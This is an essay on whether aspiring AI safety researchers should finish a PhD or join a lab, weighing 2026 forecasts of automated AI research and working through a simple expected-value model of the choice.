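They changed their minds in November mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR studied the company for 11 weeks, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the tests were. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup by October 2026, and stressed how uncertain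 this was. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back, so outsiders can't check it.

Most of the tests behind METR's estimate have clear goals and verifiable answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such tests overstate how capable AI is at messy real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. But he uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much detail, so his evidence and METR's partly cover different companies.

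The longest forecast comes from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

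| Forecast or target | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Commercial AI beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

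These dates differ partly because they are for different events. The panel's definition covers every desk job in the economy, while a superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and its forecasts were already starting to go out of date. Its median forecasts were that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time would be between three and four hours long. METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

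OpenAI's date is a target, and the company has commercial reasons to sound confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. But without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A person's safety research might stop being useful before or after any of these milestones. It could still matter afterward if people have to decide whether to trust the AI researchers. Or progress might become so fast that, even before the milestone, results come too late to affect the next model.

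### How much should a student care about the date?

Lawsen (2023) argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that expected AI progress should hardly affect the decision. In early 2023, forecasters on one site put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at July 2027, with a 41 per cent chance that it would arrive after January 2029 and a 9 per cent chance that it had already arrived. Even if all work after AGI arrived were useless, someone who delayed for six years would keep 41/91, or 45 per cent, of their expected impact. A PhD that made them a little over twice as useful would therefore be worth the delay, although it would end after the median date.

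Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought even this exaggerated the downside of a PhD. PhD students do research as they train, and some of it is influential. People who go straight to a job also spend a year or two learning the basics. He advised readers to think mainly about fit, since how well a PhD suits someone can easily change their impact by more than a factor of two.

The same calculation gives very different answers with the 2026 forecasts. The panel's medians imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039, so a student who delayed six years would keep more than 80 per cent of their impact. A PhD would only need to make them about a quarter more useful to make up for the delay. A student who mostly believed the AI Futures Project might see a 20 per cent chance that their research would still matter in six years, and would need the PhD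 to make them five times as useful, which few PhDs could do.

Lawsen's argument works for small changes in the forecast, but the dates now in dispute are too far apart for fit alone to decide the choice. A commenter on his post similarly said that moving the median from 25 years away to 20 should change little, but that the probability of less than ten years could matter a lot.

A rival approach is to plan for the AI arrival date at which one's work would have the highest expected impact. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* asks readers to make separate plans for AI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and to estimate how much good each plan would do if its date were right. They then multiply each estimate by the probability of that date and follow the plan with the highest result.

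Suppose a student gives 2027, 2032 and 2042 probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and thinks the plans for those dates would do 1, 4 and 5 units of good. Multiplying each probability by the plan's value gives 0.5, 1.2 and 1.0, so the student should plan for 2032 even though 2027 is the most likely date. The rule leaves out what the 2032 plan would achieve if AI arrived in 2027 or 2042, so it is better to estimate each plan's value at all three dates, weight those values by probability and add them up. The post partly accounts for this by suggesting that cautious people blend their plans.

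People disagree about whether work counts for more if AI arrives soon. The commenter on Lawsen's post argued that it does, because the field is small now and some research has to happen in sequence. Ten people working for ten years can therefore achieve far more than 100 people working for one year. The commenter estimated that a year spent building up the field now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of the same work ten years from now. Lawsen replied that people working just before the critical period will know much more about the systems they need to make safe, and that people who can lead research may become more valuable as more junior researchers join and need direction.

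Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that if AI research is automated soon, the safety community won't have time to spend most of its money well or to get much safety work out of the new AI systems.

How much good someone could do in the next year also depends on the skills they already have. The post with the three-date rule was partly a warning to newcomers who drop everything because they expect AI soon, even though they lack the skills to help in time. But a lab that offers a third-year student a place on its safety team evidently thinks they can help now, so expecting AI soon is a much stronger reason for that student to leave the PhD.

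### If AI does the junior work, is a PhD worth more or less?

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation, according to Fortune (2026).

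The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gave more figures in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that an average OpenAI researcher now manages agents that do almost six workdays of work a day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI is substantially involved in more than 90 per cent of research work, and in August Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks, under human supervision. Much of this information comes from the companies' own assessments.

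The agents mostly do what a research contributor does. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* lists coding, evaluations, fixing research infrastructure and monitoring runs, while people decide what needs doing. It also notes that the 3.1-workday figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to the agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Still, a student who leaves a PhD to become a contributor is choosing the job that AI is learning to do fastest.

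Expected AI progress seems to favour staying in a PhD long enough to learn to choose what to research. *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (新浪科技, 2026) reports that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, compared Claude in a June talk to a hard-working graduate student who executes very well but has no research taste. He asks Claude a high-level question, gets back the analysis and graphs, and decides what to do next. He no longer writes code himself.

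But taste may not stay scarce for as long as a PhD takes, so a student can't count on it to keep them useful in 2032. When Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to METR's estimate, it typically implied that AI's research taste had already matched a median researcher's by September 2026. They inferred this from the speed of progress rather than measuring taste directly, which would be hard. Sohl-Dickstein said that if an AI passed a test of taste, people might just conclude that the test was bad.

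AI could also shorten the training. If agents cut a six-month project to two months, a student would see the results of six ideas a year instead of two, and Gleave's estimate of five years to become a research lead might be too long. Phillip Isola, who supervises PhD students at MIT, expects a smaller gain. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), he says he thinks that understanding a subject deeply will take almost as many hours as before, because the human brain is the limit. He could be right about understanding even if students get much faster at testing ideas.

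Someone who hands all the execution to AI may never learn to spot a bad result. Sohl-Dickstein still wants young researchers to have some programming experience, to check whether the data behind a graph are consistent, and to write their own first drafts, because he thinks writing is how people work out what they mean. These skills also matter because, according to the AI Security Institute's letter, AI still can't interpret ambiguous results on its own, and labs may soon produce more code and experiments than their staff can check.

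*In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) argues that keeping a person "in the loop" achieves nothing if that person no longer understands the research well enough to correct the AI. This is a good argument for training experts, but AI labs could train some of them too. Their staff can also learn with the strongest models, some of which the labs may never release.

AI progress can also make a particular thesis obsolete. Sohl-Dickstein warned that a researcher could spend two years on a problem and then find that anyone could get a better result by asking the newest model. He recommended faster projects, and questions that become more useful as models improve. For a safety researcher, how to check research done by AI is probably a better thesis topic than a weakness in one current model.

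Isola sees it as a strength of the PhD that students can change direction when the field does. They have less freedom to do so in an industrial doctorate with a research programme agreed three years ahead. Anyone signing up for one in 2027 should ask how easily the company and the university could change the topic.

### Keeping options open

Because enrolling doesn't lock students in, as Chughtai noted, they can leave if AI moves faster than expected. Lawsen also thought it easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one, but he cautioned that people who prepare for AI to come late may not learn of their mistake until it arrives, whereas those who prepare for it to come soon can change plans if it doesn't.

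The option to leave is most useful if the student keeps learning things that could change their mind. A commenter on the three-date post pointed out that revisiting a plan often doesn't help if the plan produces no new evidence. A student could spend three years in a university group without finding out whether they would do better work at a lab. A leave of absence or an internship would help them find out. A simple model can estimate how much that information is worth.

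### A worked model

Suppose a student has three years of a PhD left and an offer from a lab. If people's safety research matters this year, the probability that it still matters next year is s. In the lab job, the student would do 2 units of useful research a year, starting now. If they finished the PhD, they would do 1 unit a year for three years and then 3 a year as a research lead. The expected totals are:

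- Lab job: 2 + 2s + 2s² + … = 2/(1 − s)
- Finishing: 1 + s + s² + 3s³ + 3s⁴ + … = (1 + 2s³)/(1 − s)

Finishing is better if 2s³ is more than 1, which requires s to be above about 0.794. Since s³ is the chance that research still matters in three years, finishing is better if that chance is above 50%.

| s | Average years for which research matters | Lab job | Finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
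| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 10.12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 24.58 |

A student who doesn't know s should average the totals. If 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, the lab job averages 12 and finishing averages 13.54. The chance that research still matters in three years is then only 43 per cent, but finishing has the higher average because there is more time to benefit from it if AI comes late. This supports Lawsen's warning against planning around the median. However, the lab job would be better if early work were urgent enough that each unit counted more than about three times as much in the short scenario as in the long one.

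The student could also take a year's leave for the lab job and then return. They would do 2 units in the first year and then, with probability s, get the full value of finishing. Their total is a weighted average of the other two, (1 − s) times the lab job's total plus s times the total for finishing, so it can't beat both. In this model, taking leave and then returning is never the best choice if the student learns nothing that could change the plan.

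Leave becomes attractive if it lets the student learn how productive they are at the lab. Suppose their output there is equally likely to be 3 units a year or 1, and they will know which after a year. If it is 3, they stay, and the remaining total is 15. If it is 1, they return to the PhD, which is worth 10.12. At s = 0.8, leave is now worth 2 + 0.8 × 12.56, or about 12.05, compared with 10 for taking the job permanently and 10.12 for finishing the PhD without trying the lab.

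Almost all of that gain comes from being able to return to the PhD. If the chance of readmission is only 50%, a student who does badly at the lab has an even chance of being stuck there at 1 unit a year, and the value of leave falls to about 11.0. Nobody has good figures on how many students return, so the chance of readmission is the number in this calculation most worth asking the department about.

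### Why an internship may be cheaper

A summer internship might give the student the same information in three months, with no risk of losing the PhD place. If it delays the PhD by three months, its value at s = 0.8 is about 12.4, slightly higher than that of leave with a guaranteed return and much higher than that of leave with an even chance of return.

But an intern doesn't yet have a job, and the figure of 12.4 depends on the lab making an offer to anyone who would do well there. The internship beats guaranteed leave only if the chance of an offer is at least 85 per cent, and beats the riskier leave if the chance is at least about 40 per cent. A student at MIT or Berkeley, where a return is uncertain, should therefore usually prefer the internship. A Stanford student who already has an offer, and whose adviser will keep a project open, might do better to take the leave.

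An intern may also learn less in three months than in a year. They can find out how quickly the team works and whether they like working there, but not whether the lab will let them choose their own projects after two years.

### What the model leaves out

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only people who finish the PhD reach 3 units a year. If someone in the lab job also reached 3 after three years, finishing the PhD could never be the better choice. Gleave and Nanda disagree about roughly this assumption, and no forecast of AI progress can settle it.

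The model also assumes the chance that research stops mattering is the same every year. Lifland and colleagues think the risk is concentrated in the near future, while the panel's forecasts imply that it rises later. The model leaves out pay, visas, career changes and the harm someone might do by helping a lab build more capable systems. It also assumes that a student who learns the lab is wrong for them will go back, despite the salary.

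### Before enrolment, in year two and near the end

With these numbers, the rule about even odds holds for any length of PhD. Only the date changes.

| Stage | Years left at the median pace | Finishing beats the lab job if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| Before enrolment | 5.7 | 0.89 |
| End of year two | 3.7 | 0.83 |
| One year before the end | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who hasn't enrolled faces the longest wait, so the case for accepting a good lab offer is strongest at this stage. It makes sense for someone without an offer to apply for PhDs anyway. The applications take between a few days and a few weeks of work, according to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, and the student needn't decide until the programme starts. Someone who applies in December 2026 would choose in about September 2027, when it should be much clearer whether the AI Futures Project was right. Meanwhile, they could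 try research through a fellowship or internship to see whether they like it enough for a PhD.

The decision is closest for a student at the end of year two, so new information is most useful to them. They should get the master's if they can and spend the next summer at a lab. Mowshowitz thinks a good plan has to work whether AI arrives in 2027 or later. A student with a master's, some papers and a lab contact is reasonably well placed in both cases.

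It would also help a student to write down in advance what would change their mind. If researchers expect AI to hit a limit, Sohl-Dickstein advises them to turn that belief into something measurable and track it. A student could decide to look for a lab job if OpenAI met its March 2028 target early, or if AI's performance on real research tasks caught up with the forecasts that Naam criticises. They could plan to stay if neither had happened by a fixed date.

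According to the table, a student with one year left should finish unless they think research will probably stop mattering within the year. But the table overstates the value of the last year, because it counts all the benefit as arriving with the degree. By then the student has probably learned most of what the PhD will teach, and might do nearly 3 units a year at a lab straight away. By leaving, they would mainly lose the credential, which matters most to someone who might want a university post or needs the work permission that comes with a doctorate.

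Some students can shorten the last year of a PhD, though. A student who has enough papers for a thesis can drop the extra chapter, ask the AI company for a start date a few months away, and submit what they have.
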